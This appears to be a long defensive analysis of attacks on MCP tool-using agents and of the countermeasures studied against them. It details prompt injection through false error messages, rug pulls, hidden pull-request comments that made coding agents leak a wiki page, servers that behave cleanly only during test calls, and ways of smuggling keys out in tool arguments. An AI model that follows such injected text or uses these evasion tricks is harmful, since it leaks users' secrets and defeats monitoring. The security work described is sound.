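Zhao and colleagues tested how well scanners detect malicious servers. They wrote a program that assembles complete servers from harmless and malicious parts. With ten tools and ten resources, it can produce more than a million combinations. They generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their 12 attack categories, and ran two popular open-source scanners on them. They counted a detection only if the scanner identified the attack itself, not an unrelated problem.

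The first scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, analyses tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools. It caught four of the 120 servers. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, so it caught none of the ten that attacked through tool output.

The other scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model (GPT-4o in this test) to inspect the configuration and source code. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code and seven of the ten with malicious code inside a tool, but only two of the ten that attacked through tool output. Each generated server came with its source code, so the scanner probably had access to the malicious text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scanner has trouble detecting subtly misleading language. Finding harmful commands in code is evidently easier for a model than judging whether a sentence in that code will mislead another model.

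Two detections out of ten are consistent with a true detection rate of about 3% to 56%. The output category also includes phishing and false information, so the test doesn't measure detection of false errors alone. Both scanners may have improved since 2025, and a newer model might judge the text better than GPT-4o did. But a better model would not help if the false error came from an upstream service, because the server's code would not contain it.

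The scanners also had practical drawbacks. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per scan, and its results varied between runs. mcp-scan has to launch a server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

### Why fingerprints catch a rug pull

Kosman uses "rug pull" for an attack in which a server presents a clean tool definition for the user to approve and later replaces it with a poisoned one. In an example from *MCP-38*, a security team audits and approves a server. Weeks later, an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the description of its file-reading tool, and the tool then leaks thousands of SSH keys.

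An attacker can also prepare the change in advance. Zhao and colleagues point out that a server's setup instructions may include an option that downloads the latest version every time the host starts. A user who read the original code and found it safe could be running different code after the next restart.

A host can detect a changed definition by comparing fingerprints. It runs the approved definition through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string, and stores that string as the fingerprint. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The host calculates a new fingerprint whenever it fetches the definition. If the two differ, it can block the tool until the user approves the new version. *MCP-38* reports that MCP has no built-in way to do this and recommends that clients store the fingerprints of approved definitions.

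A tool can return a poisoned result without any change to its definition. Suppose a user approves the weather tool on 1 March, and the API behind it returns ordinary forecasts until 14 March, when it returns a false error. The tool has the same name, description and parameters on both days, so the fingerprints match and the host correctly detects no change to the definition.

The host could not solve this by fingerprinting results as well. A legitimate weather tool returns different text from day to day, so the host could not tell from a changed fingerprint whether the new text was malicious.

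### Signed definitions

Cryptographic signatures add proof of who wrote a definition. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an extension to MCP in which the provider signs each definition with a private key and the client verifies it with the matching public key. The client also stores the version and fingerprint that the user approved. It asks for approval again if the provider releases a new version, or if the content has changed under the same version number.

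This would make it much harder for an attacker to impersonate a well-known company's tool, but attackers could still sign malicious tools of their own. It also would not help with the weather tool, because the developer's signature on the definition remains valid whatever the API returns.

In addition to the tool definition, ETDI lets a provider include a fingerprint of the backend's API contract, a formal description of the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. If the provider changes the contract, the fingerprint changes and the user has to approve the tool again. But a contract typically specifies the format of an error message, not its wording. Kosman's weather API could declare that it answers invalid requests with status 400 and a line of text, then put a false error in that line without breaking the contract.

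Bhatt and colleagues use "rug pull" more broadly than Kosman, to include changes in what an approved tool does. In their example, a user approves a tool that downloads a new wallpaper every day. The provider later changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The provider leaves the version number at 1.0 to avoid a new approval.

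Under ETDI, any change to a tool's functionality requires a new signed version. A client can enforce this for the definition and the contract by comparing them with the approved versions. But it depends on the provider to report changes to code it never sees, and a malicious provider won't report them.

ETDI's permission system might still stop the wallpaper tool, which has permission to use the internet and change the wallpaper but not to read documents. The system would be less effective against a false error, because the agent reads the secret with a different tool that has permission to read files. The proposal includes checking calls against policies while the agent is running, but not checking the text that tools return.

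### Source-code review

Source-code review is the only way to find a false error directly without running the tool, as it would with Kosman's calculator. It works only if the reviewer has the same code that will run.

A reviewer can't be sure that a remote server runs the code they reviewed. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that a deployed server may differ substantially from its registry entry, because the operator may run another version or have changed the settings. *MCP-38* adds that some servers load part of their code from elsewhere when they run. Their behaviour can therefore change even though the package the reviewer read stays the same.

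How well automated code analysis works also depends on the programming language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser, which examines code without running it, found both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because it could not properly parse JavaScript. When the researchers ran those seven servers and monitored their behaviour, they identified all of them.

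That result supports running a server rather than just reading its code, but the nine servers had flaws that a monitor can detect on the machine, such as executing commands or opening files outside the permitted folder. A tool that returns a false error may do nothing except return text, so a tester also has to read the results.

### What trial calls have looked for

Trial calls show the tester a tool's real results, so they can reveal a false error from an upstream service. A single call would expose Kosman's weather API in the version he published.

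Testers learn more if they call tools thoroughly. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) planted marked data in files, environment variables and tool inputs, then checked whether the marks appeared in text that a model would read. After a shallow scan to see which servers would run, it used the tools' schemas to make more detailed calls to 33 of the projects that had passed, and found marked data reaching the model in 12 of them. The scan looked for data leaking into a tool's output, but thorough calls also matter for finding false errors, because checking only that a server starts doesn't show what its tools return.

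Padilla's survey is the largest test of live servers by this method. In July 2026, he searched eleven sources, including package registries and internet scanning services, and confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet. He tested 414 of them with a program of 34 modules, 21 of which interact with the live server.

Most of the calls he describes were simulated attacks on the server, such as database commands in search queries, file paths leading outside the permitted folder, and web addresses that could make the server contact a cloud provider's internal systems. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. One server, for example, passed search queries to its database without sanitising them, which could have let an outsider retrieve extra records.

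An attack that uses a false error goes in the opposite direction, from the server to the agent. Padilla explicitly excludes indirect prompt injection against the client from his study, but he reports 22 servers with a weakness he calls prompt injection via tool output. His program tested for it by sending text to a tool and looking for signs such as the same text in the reply. This test can show that a server repeats an outsider's text, but it isn't designed to find a server that writes its own malicious message.

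His test for rug pulls wouldn't find a false error either. The program requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports a rug pull if a tool's name or the fingerprint of its schema has changed without notice, so Kosman's weather tool would pass.

The survey therefore does not estimate how many public servers return false errors, but it does show how quickly a review can go out of date. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were no longer reachable three days later. He attributes this mostly to temporary deployments, such as test versions that developers start and shut down. If a server reappears at another address, an earlier review of it may no longer apply.

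### How MCPShield handles servers that change

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates trial calls and adds checks that continue after approval. It sits between the agent and the server. Before the agent uses a server, a language model reads each tool's definition and invents arguments for it, by default four sets per tool. For the weather tool, these might be four dates.

The model then judges each result separately and marks it for rejection if it contains instructions or other malicious content, or if it doesn't fit the tool's description. MCPShield rejects the server if more than half of the results are marked. Otherwise the model reviews all the results together and decides whether to trust the server. If a false error appeared in one of the trials, the model would have a good chance of noticing it, because the message would contain an instruction unrelated to the weather.

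MCPShield's weakness is that it marks every trial call as a mock call with a flag the server can read. One of the researchers' own test servers checks this flag and secretly changes files and contacts outside addresses only when the call is real. It still adds suspicious text to its results during the trial, which MCPShield can detect, but a more careful attacker would hold back that text too.

MCPShield has two more stages for servers that pass the trial. While the agent uses a tool, MCPShield runs the server in a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network, and records what the server does. It also treats the first five calls as a baseline. After every three further calls, the model compares recent behaviour with that baseline and rates the change from 1 to 5, and a high rating leads to rejection. The model can report signs such as a sudden rise in errors, instructions in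 the output and requests for API keys, all of which could indicate a false error.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 16 rug pulls, in which a server behaved normally at first and switched to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. Every attack succeeded against agents without MCPShield. With it, agents stopped an average of 79% to 98% of the attacks, depending on the model. The trial calls made before use contributed 2 to 55 percentage points of that rate. For five of the six models, the sandbox and the later comparisons accounted for most of the stopped attacks, which supports checking a server after approval.

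These results may not apply to false errors. The sandbox monitors the server for actions such as writing files or connecting to unexpected addresses. In Kosman's weather attack, the server does neither, because it sends the key to the same API as usual.

The periodic comparison could detect the false error, but it might be too late. Suppose MCPShield runs comparisons after calls 8 and 11. The weather tool returns a false error on call 9, and the agent sends the key on call 10. MCPShield may reject the server after the next comparison, but the attacker already has the key.

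Across all six groups of attacks in the study, MCPShield raised the average share of attacks stopped from 10.05% to 95.30%. None of the example servers the paper describes uses a false error to request a secret. Zhou and colleagues tested servers that users run themselves, and left better support for remote servers and resistance to adaptive attackers for future work. Some models also rejected many harmless servers. The average false-alarm rate was 2.35% with GPT-4o-mini but 29.41% with Qwen3-235B.

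### How many trial calls are enough

Suppose a tool returns a false error on a share *p* of its calls, at random and independently each time. The probability that one trial call misses it is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of calls with a false error | Chance of seeing one in 4 trials | Chance of seeing one in 100 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
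|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34.4% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

MCPShield's default of four trials per tool would usually miss a false error that appeared on one call in ten. If the error appeared on one call in 1,000, a tester who made 100 calls would still miss it more than nine times out of ten. The attacker would lose little by keeping the rate that low, because a popular tool that received 10,000 real calls a day would still return about ten false errors daily.

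A program can easily make 2,995 calls to a free weather tool. This is harder if each call costs money, sends an email or changes a customer's records. Somebody also has to examine the results, and a model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 30 false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that trial calls are as likely as real ones to trigger the false error, but an attacker has good reason to make them less likely to do so. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) draws a parallel with malicious software, which security researchers have long run in sandboxes to see what it does. Much of it now checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds any.

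A malicious server can do this more easily than malware, which has to work out from inside the researcher's machine whether someone is watching. The operator of a remote server runs the code on their own machine and can decide how to answer each request. They might return a false error only after a certain date, only to requests from one company's network, or only once a user has made 50 calls. With MCPShield, they could wait for a call without the mock flag.

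If the condition never occurs during testing, *p* is zero for every trial call, and the formula gives zero for any value of *n*. No number of clean results would then show what the server does when the condition is met.

Testers can narrow the gap by making trial calls resemble real ones. They can use the same host, network and type of account, leave out any flag that marks the calls as tests, and repeat them on different days. But they can't reproduce a condition they don't know about, such as a check for the name of the attacker's intended victim.

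### What review still achieves

Reviews of tool definitions still catch attacks placed there, and those attacks remain a serious threat. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, for example, GPT-5 followed instructions in poisoned tool descriptions far more often than instructions in false error messages. A company running agents on GPT-5 would gain more from checking definitions than from looking for false errors.

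A review can also reveal how a tool would leak a secret. Kosman's calculator has a clean definition, but it includes an unexplained free-text parameter, `sidenote`, that isn't needed to add two numbers. A reviewer who asked what each parameter was for could reject the tool without knowing what it would return.

Kosman recommends that hosts accept only vetted schema structures and parameters, and flag anything unexpected. For the weather tool, a reviewer could ask the developer to replace the free-text date with two whole numbers.

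Fingerprints become more useful after such a change. If the host stores the fingerprint of the stricter definition and rejects any argument that isn't a whole number in the permitted range, the API can still return a false error, but the agent can no longer put a private key into the next weather call. To make that possible again, the attacker would have to add a text parameter to the definition, which would change the fingerprint.

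This works only for tools with narrow inputs, and an attacker can still use a false error to tell the agent to send the secret with a different tool, as Patel and Pai did with email.

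## Checking and restricting results before the model acts on them

While the agent is running, the host receives a false error message before the model does, so it can mark the text as untrusted, search it for instructions or replace it with a fixed code. Developers can also train models to resist malicious results, and a separate checker can examine what the agent plans to do next.

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these defences on the same attacks. Its benchmark includes 150 cases in which a tool returns a false error with malicious recovery instructions. In the paper's example, the instructions send the agent to a different tool, so the results may not carry over to errors that request a secret. The table shows how often the false errors succeeded against two models from 2025, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack. VIGIL is also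 the name of the researchers' own system, which checks each planned step against the user's request.

| Defence | False errors that succeeded, Qwen3-max | False errors that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3-max | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.33% | 48.67% | 79.59% | 65.31% |
| Marking | 60.00% | 52.00% | 77.55% | 73.47% |
| Classifier | 32.67% | 28.67% | 43.88% | 34.69% |
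| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% | 46.79% | 30.84% |
| VIGIL | 3.33% | 2.67% | 74.49% | 40.82% |

With CaMeL, the agent sets its plan before it calls any tool, so an error message can't add a step. This stopped every false-error attack, but it also prevented the agent from recovering after an error, and the agent completed at most 2% of the users' tasks under this attack.

### Marking results as untrusted data

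A program marks a result by putting delimiters around it, and the model's instructions state that anything between the delimiters is data, not a command. Microsoft calls this spotlighting.

In the test by Lin and colleagues, marking barely changed how often false errors succeeded. It worked better when the malicious instruction arrived in a result that reported success, lowering the attack's success rate from 75% to 59% on Qwen3-max and from 57% to 33% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A likely reason for this difference is that a false error doesn't have to work as a command. A model can treat the text purely as data and still conclude that the tool needs a certain file.

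Marking also fails if a developer forgets to apply it. Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a platform where companies store code and manage projects, lets an agent work with a user's projects under that user's permissions. Microsoft had added spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs, but not to the tool that returns a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a written description. In July 2026, The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, reported that the company Manifold Security had found the gap and built an attack that used it.

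A pull-request description can contain HTML comments, which the website hides but the server returns in full. In Manifold's demonstration, a contributor to one project opens an ordinary-looking pull request with a hidden comment, and a reviewer with wider access asks an agent to review it. The agent follows the hidden text. It starts an automated job in a different project, reads a confidential wiki page that the contributor can't open, and posts it as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor can read it. Manifold reproduced this with the coding agents Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The attack needs an agent that can run tools without asking the user, which is how Manifold tested it.

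Microsoft described the behaviour as a known class of AI risk. It pointed out that the attacker must already have write access to a project, and advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. But a reviewer who follows that advice on the website won't see the hidden comment. On 21 July The Hacker News found that the current source code still had the gap, but it knew of no use of the technique outside Manifold's tests.

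The hidden instruction came from a third party, and neither the server nor the tool was malicious. False errors present the same coverage problem. Microsoft applied the marking one tool at a time, so protection depended on a developer remembering to add it to each tool, and a missing marker is hard to notice from outside.

A host can close this gap by marking every result itself, including errors. It has to do this anyway to mark text from a malicious server, because the server's operator has no reason to label that text as untrusted.

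### Classifiers that look for attacks

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that checks whether a tool result or a record of the agent's calls looks like an attack. If so, the host can block the call or withhold the result.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* tested a defence called MCIP. MCIP's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on structured records of conversations containing risky behaviour, so that it would recognise risks in an agent's tool use. Across ten models and all twelve attack types, MCIP lowered average attack success from 40.35% to 28.69%, a relative drop of about 29%. It also lowered the share of user tasks that agents completed from 56.50% to 48.91%, a relative drop of about 13%.

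The tradeoff between security and task completion was much better for some models than for others. With Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 47% to 24%, while task completion fell by only three percentage points. With GPT-5, attack success fell by four points and task completion by fourteen, so GPT-5 arguably did better without MCIP. The researchers attribute part of the drop in task completion to blocked calls. If MCIP blocks a parameter because the tool shouldn't receive it, the call may fail for lack of an argument, and the user's task then fails too.

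These averages include attacks through tool names, descriptions and parameters, so they don't show how well MCIP detects false errors. Lin and colleagues tested a classifier separately on false errors and on results that reported success. It was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to spot injected instructions. When the instructions came in a result that reported success, the classifier cut the share of attacks that worked from 75% to 8% on Qwen3-max and from 57% to 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they came in a false error, it cut the share by only about half on both models. Genuine errors often contain a next step too, so a malicious one may stand out less in an error than in a search result or a bank statement.

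Patel and Pai recommend a simpler filter that flags action words such as "run", "send" and "delete" in error messages. Genuine errors often contain instructions too, so this filter would raise many false alarms. It would also miss attacks that use other verbs. Neither of Kosman's messages, for example, contains any of those three words.

Kosman suggests looking for results that request information, especially sensitive data or access to files. A filter built on this advice would catch both of his examples, since each names a private key file. It would be less likely to catch a request for a secret the tool could plausibly need, such as its own API key.

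### Fixed error codes in place of free text

A host can withhold the attacker's sentences from the model instead of marking them or running a classifier on them. Patel and Pai recommend separating technical error codes from "help text", and a strict host would give the model only the code.

Suppose a user asks for the weather on 14 March and the model writes the date as `14/03`, but the tool expects the month first. An honest service that can return free-text error messages might reply that there is no fourteenth month and that the date should be `03/14`. The model then corrects the date and gets the forecast. A malicious service can use a free-text error message to request a private key.

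With fixed error codes, the server picks a code from a short list the host already knows, such as "invalid format", and names the parameter at fault. The host discards everything else and gives the model a sentence written by the host's developer, such as "`date_str` has the wrong format." The model can check the tool's description, which gives the format as month and day, and correct the date. A malicious service can still return this code for a valid date. The agent might then try several formats and give up, but nothing in the message would lead it to a key file.

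If a tool can report errors only as codes from a list, the agent loses any explanation the list doesn't cover. For example, if a flight-booking tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the code "invalid value" includes neither the rule nor today's date. The agent may then repeat its mistake, as Cursor did when it kept choosing dates in 2024. The list's designers could add a code for dates that are too early, with a field that accepts only a date. But they would have to foresee every such rule, and some useful replies don't fit into narrow fields. A notes tool that lists the available notes after a failed request has to return their names, and an attacker can write anything in a name.

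*MCP Error Actionability*, a post on an independent site about OpenAI's Codex, summarises an August 2026 audit in which Rishabh Mehan measured this dependence on free text. He caused 21 failures on ten live MCP servers. From the structured fields alone, a client could tell that something had failed in 18 cases but could not identify the cause in any of them. With the free text, it could identify the cause in 19. A small Llama model chose the right kind of response in 42 of 105 decisions when it saw standardised results, and in all 105 when the text named the action to take. Current servers would therefore have to change before a host could drop their error text without making its agents noticeably worse.

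Mehan also built a prototype of a fuller error format. It contains a code for the cause, a pointer to the parameter at fault, a recommended type of response, and fields that show whether a retry is safe and whether the failed call changed anything. The format still includes a text message, which can carry a false error if the host passes it to the model. The host should also check the code, because an attacker could put a sentence in that field if the host accepts any string there.

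Even with a strict list, a legitimate-looking code for an expired login can be enough to make an agent submit a credential, as happened in Xu and Wu's experiment. The host could prevent this by handling authentication errors itself and never passing them to the model.

Codes also apply only to results flagged as errors, and Kosman's messages weren't flagged. To stop them, the host would have to restrict successful results too, for instance by accepting only a number from a weather tool. That would also work for a calculator, but a tool that returns documentation or pull requests is useless without free text.

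### Replacing results with a hook

Users can make such changes themselves if their host supports hooks, which are small programs that run at set points, such as after a tool call. According to the post *MCP Error Actionability*, version 0.151.0 of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, lets extensions inspect or replace an MCP result before it reaches the model. The post cites OpenAI's release notes but uses two different names for the hook, so developers should check the details in OpenAI's documentation before relying on them.

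If the feature works as the post describes, a company could enforce fixed error codes on servers it doesn't control. Its hook would read each result and replace the text of any error with a sentence the company wrote.

The sample hooks in the post are meant to help agents recover from honest errors and would do little against a false one. One of them stops immediately if the error flag isn't set, so it would ignore both of Kosman's messages. If the flag is set but there is no code, it copies the server's text into a field called `systemMessage`, intended for the agent. If Codex gives that field more authority than a tool result, as its name suggests, the hook would make a false error more persuasive.

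Another sample hook blocks a second call to the same tool with the same arguments. It would not block the retry in Kosman's attack, because the model has changed the arguments by adding the key.

The post's suggested instructions for the agent are more useful here. After an authentication error, the agent should stop and ask the user to log in again. If an error has no code, the agent should show its text to the user and not retry. An agent that followed the second rule would stop at a false error before reading the secret. But these are prompt instructions, and the post reports no test of how reliably an agent follows them when a tool result contradicts them.

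### Training the model to resist

Training can make a model less likely to act on malicious text wherever the text appears, so this defense doesn't depend on a developer covering every tool. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on their own mistakes. They started with recordings of agents completing tasks through real MCP tools and inserted malicious instructions into some of the results. At each step, they had the small model propose three actions, some of which followed the attacker's instructions. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote an explanation that identified the injected instruction and compared the proposed actions with the correct one. The researchers trained the small model to produce the explanation followed by the correct action.

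On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, this lowered attack success from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 28% to 37% for the Llama model but fell from 61% to 52% for Qwen3-8B.

An attacker who can revise the message is harder to resist, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The success rate against the trained Qwen3-8B stayed near zero for much of the attacker's training and ended at 17%. The rate against Meta-SecAlign, an existing model that its developers had also trained to resist injection, ended above 60%, even though Meta-SecAlign had done slightly better than the trained Llama model on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

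The training seems to have worked because of the comparison with past mistakes. Removing the analysis of the model's own proposed actions, while keeping the part of the explanation that identified the injection, raised the attacker's final success rate on Qwen3-8B from 17% to 65%. The model also has to reason before it acts. Turning off its reasoning raised attack success on AgentDojo from 1.05% to 14.33%, so a developer who did this to save time would lose most of the benefit.

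None of this work tests false errors specifically, and the training data may fit them poorly. The researchers inserted instructions into results that otherwise worked, so the correct next action was always the one the agent would have taken without the insertion. After an error, genuine or false, the agent has no working result to continue from. The model has to learn which suggested fixes to accept, and it can't learn that by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction. Kosman recommends training or prompting models to recognise that a request for a private key is highly abnormal for most tools, which is closer to the judgement needed to handle a false error.

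### Checking the next step before taking it

VIGIL does not rely on recognising the malicious text. It checks the action that the agent proposes after reading the text. It uses language models in several separate roles:

1. One model reads only the user's request and draws up constraints, such as that the task concerns travel and may involve payments only to merchants. It hasn't seen any tool output, so a false error can't influence the constraints.
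2. Another rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency.
3. The agent considers several possible next steps without carrying them out.
4. A verifier rejects any step that breaks the constraints or isn't needed for the user's request. If it rejects a step, the agent goes back and tries another.

In Kosman's weather example, the rewriting might turn the demand for a key into a plain statement that the service requires the contents of the key file. The statement would still be false, so the verifier would have to stop the attack. A constraint that limits the task to weather lookups would stop it without any need to judge the error message.

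The researchers' tests on Qwen3-max support this account. Removing the verifier raised the average success rate of their five types of tool-based attack from 8% to 45%. Removing the rewriting instead raised it to 24%.

False errors had low success rates, but users often did not get what they asked for. Under this attack, agents with VIGIL completed the task and avoided the malicious step in only 14.67% of cases on Qwen3-max and 12.67% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the remaining cases, both the attack and the task failed. This is better than a leak, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent would still succeed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL also reduced ordinary task completion from 65% to 41%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a cautious verifier.

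VIGIL is slower than an unprotected agent because it considers several paths at each step, although it saves some time by remembering approved paths. It is also harder to apply to open-ended work, as its designers acknowledge, because the constraints come from the initial request and can't change. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather, the constraints can rule out access to a private key. They may not if the user asks why a deployment is failing, since the agent could have good reason to open configuration files and test a login.

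### Watching the calls that follow an error

A host can apply a simpler version of the same idea by monitoring the order of calls. Kosman advises watching for unexpected calls or other actions immediately after a tool error. In the weather attack, the call to the file server is the warning sign, because a forecast doesn't normally require a file.

The host has to act on that sign before the agent retries the call. Once the agent has read the key file, the key is in the conversation but hasn't yet gone to the weather API. A monitor that only writes to a log that someone reads the next morning will help with the investigation but won't stop the key from being sent.

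Agents often make extra calls to recover from genuine errors. Kosman doesn't say how to tell these from suspicious calls, and he reports no tests of his advice. Comparing the calls with the user's task can help. For the Azure DevOps attack, The Hacker News suggests searching an agent's records of code reviews for jobs started in other projects, wiki pages read and comments posted. It also recommends not giving a code-review agent the tools for these actions, since a review doesn't need them.

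A false error may not carry MCP's error flag, so a monitor should treat every result as a possible cause of the next call. If an earlier result has already put the secret into the conversation, the agent makes no unexpected call for the monitor to detect. It goes straight from the false error to a retry that contains the secret, and only a limit on outgoing data can stop the leak.

### Authenticating the source of an error

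Patel and Pai also recommend verifying where an error message came from before the model acts on it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that would do this. A platform vendor such as Anthropic or Cursor would issue each server a signed certificate listing what the server may do. Each message would carry a code calculated from its contents and a secret key, so that the host could confirm which server sent the message and that nobody had altered it. The extension would also require the user's permission before data from one server went to another.

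These checks would stop an attacker who impersonates a trusted server or changes its replies on the way to the host. They can't help if the attacker controls the authenticated server, because its certificate is valid, the code on its false error is correct, and the host confirms that the server sent the message. The weather attack would also pass, because the honest weather server did send the reply, which it had received from a malicious API. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP does not address a server with valid credentials that returns malicious content.

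They nevertheless report that it reduced the success rate of attacks through tool responses from 52.1% to 14.2% in tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They don't report how much each part of the extension contributed. Authentication doesn't establish whether a message from the right server is true, so the permission step probably accounts for much of the reduction. That step would apply to Kosman's weather attack, in which the key has to pass from the file server to the weather server.

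The permission step depends on users reviewing every request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot assumed this in their measurements, but they warn that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow".

The reported figures for AttestMCP's isolation between servers are also inconsistent. AttestMCP asks for permission by default, and in a comparison of isolation settings, 31.7% of attacks between servers succeeded under that setting. But the final results give 8.7% for AttestMCP, which is the comparison's figure for a complete ban on passing data between servers. Under that ban, agents finished only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation.

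Certificates would also need wide adoption. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a later proposal for verifying servers, notes that public MCP servers publish no such attestation today and argues that only the owner of the MCP specification can establish a common format. Until most servers have certificates, a host that rejected those without one would lose most of its tools. During the transition, AttestMCP therefore accepts uncertified servers by default and shows the user a warning, so an attacker's uncertified server could connect in the same way.

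## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach and out of its outgoing calls

Filters, training and certificates are meant to stop the model from acting on a false error, but all of them sometimes fail. A host can also plan for that failure by keeping the key out of the agent's reach or refusing to send it. Then the model can't leak the key even if it fully believes the weather API's false error. Each of these limits also interferes with some legitimate work.

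### Limiting what the agent can read

In the weather attack, the model calls a file server to read the user's SSH key. A file server that can open only the current project's folder couldn't return the key, so the model would have nothing to send. But broader access is easy to grant. When Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients, their file server could open three folders, including the user's entire home folder, where SSH keys are normally stored.

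The limit has to cover every way of reading the file, because an agent with a shell tool can print the key without using the file server. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, therefore recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, for example with AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. These can deny a process any files and networks it doesn't need, whatever the model outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest running agents in a container or virtual machine, and listing `.env` and `.ssh` in the ignore files that some coding assistants check. Ignore files are weaker because they work only if every tool follows them.

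A user who asks the agent why an SSH login keeps failing will run into these limits, because the agent may need to look at the key file to find out.

The NSA also advises organisations to sort tools into zones by the sensitivity of their data. It cites weather data as an example of public data, and says data such as health and financial records belong in a separate, controlled zone. This helps against a false error only if no single agent works in both zones. MCP already isolates servers from one another, but the weather attack gets around that because one model reads from the file server and writes to the weather server. With two separate agents, the one that reads the false error cannot call the file server. But neither agent could then combine a private calendar with the weather forecast to pick the driest day for a site visit.

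Zones also need maintenance. The NSA warns that a developer may deploy a simple weather server without restrictions and that someone may later use it to process sensitive data about the people or equipment at a location.

### Credentials the model never sees

An agent often needs to use a credential without knowing it. OAuth already keeps access tokens out of the conversation, and a company can treat other credentials the same way. For example, the model writes a call to the project tracker, and the host adds the tracker's API key before sending it. If an attacker then uses a false error message to request that key, the model can't supply it.

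Some designs give the model a placeholder, such as `TRACKER_KEY`, which the host replaces with the real value. This is safe only if the host also checks the destination. Otherwise, a deceived model could write the placeholder into a call to a weather tool, and the host would fill in the real key.

The damage from a leaked token depends on its lifetime and scope. A token for the tracker should be useless at any other MCP server, because the July 2026 specification ties each token to one server. Lifetimes are less certain. The NSA, writing about the previous version, noted that the core specification left token expiry and rotation up to developers. The NSA also criticised the breadth of access in the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Users gave that server access to all their repositories, which let malicious tools read private code and publish it in public ones.

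Short-lived tokens can interrupt an overnight job if they expire when nobody is there to log in again. Hiding credentials from the model rules out tasks that require reading them, such as finding the stray space that makes a service reject an API key. Neither measure protects data the agent has to read to do its work, such as a contract or a customer list.

The July specification also gives the model some new sensitive strings to handle. It removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls can return an identifier for the model to send back, such as the shopping-basket identifier in the specification's example. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that anyone who can read or insert such a string may be able to use it. Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, recommends that servers validate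 the identifier on every request. If the server also checks that the identifier belongs to the user whose token came with the request, a stolen one is of little use to anyone else.

### Why a date stops the attack and free text does not

The retry in the weather attack puts the key into the `date_str` argument. The tool accepts any string there, so these are both valid calls:

- `03/14`
- `03/14 EXAMPLE-KEY-4F9C`

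A host that accepts only a real month and day in this argument would send the first call and reject the second. Because a private key is never a valid date, the host can block it without detecting that it is a key or checking whether the error message is genuine.

A date still carries a little information. There are 366 possible combinations of month and day, so one valid date can encode at most log₂ 366, or about 8.5 bits. The secret part of a common type of SSH key is 256 bits long. A free-text argument can hold the whole key in one call, but a model limited to dates would have to encode it across at least 31 calls. That is much harder to induce with an error message than a single retry, and much easier to notice.

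The host has to check each call, since a malicious server would accept anything. The NSA recommends comparing every call with a precise schema, the expected ranges and the context in which the tool will process the data, and looking for excessive size. A ten-character limit on the argument would block Kosman's retry even if the argument remained a string.

A strict date field can't take a request for average temperatures in the second half of March, so the user would need another tool for that. Search and feedback tools have to accept free text, but the host can scan their outgoing arguments for secrets. It can look for the standard header of a private key file or compare the text with the credentials it stores. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy or data-loss-prevention software for traffic to outside services. A proxy that only checks addresses would let the weather retry through, but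 software that reads the contents might catch the key.

Scans of outgoing calls find secrets with a recognisable form, so they miss text such as a paragraph from a confidential contract. A model can also get a key past a scan for simple patterns by encoding it or splitting it between calls. Scans also block legitimate transfers, such as storing a newly generated key in the company's password vault.

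VIGIL checks planned steps against the user's request, and a host could have a second model check the arguments of tool calls in the same way. The checker should receive the request and the proposed call but not the error, so that the attacker can't use the error to manipulate it too. A cautious checker would also block some legitimate calls, such as a documentation search that includes part of a log to find out why a website keeps crashing.

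All these checks inspect the argument itself. The NSA adds that developers should block or restrict passing on a parameter when its source is ambiguous. To do that, the host must record where the data came from.

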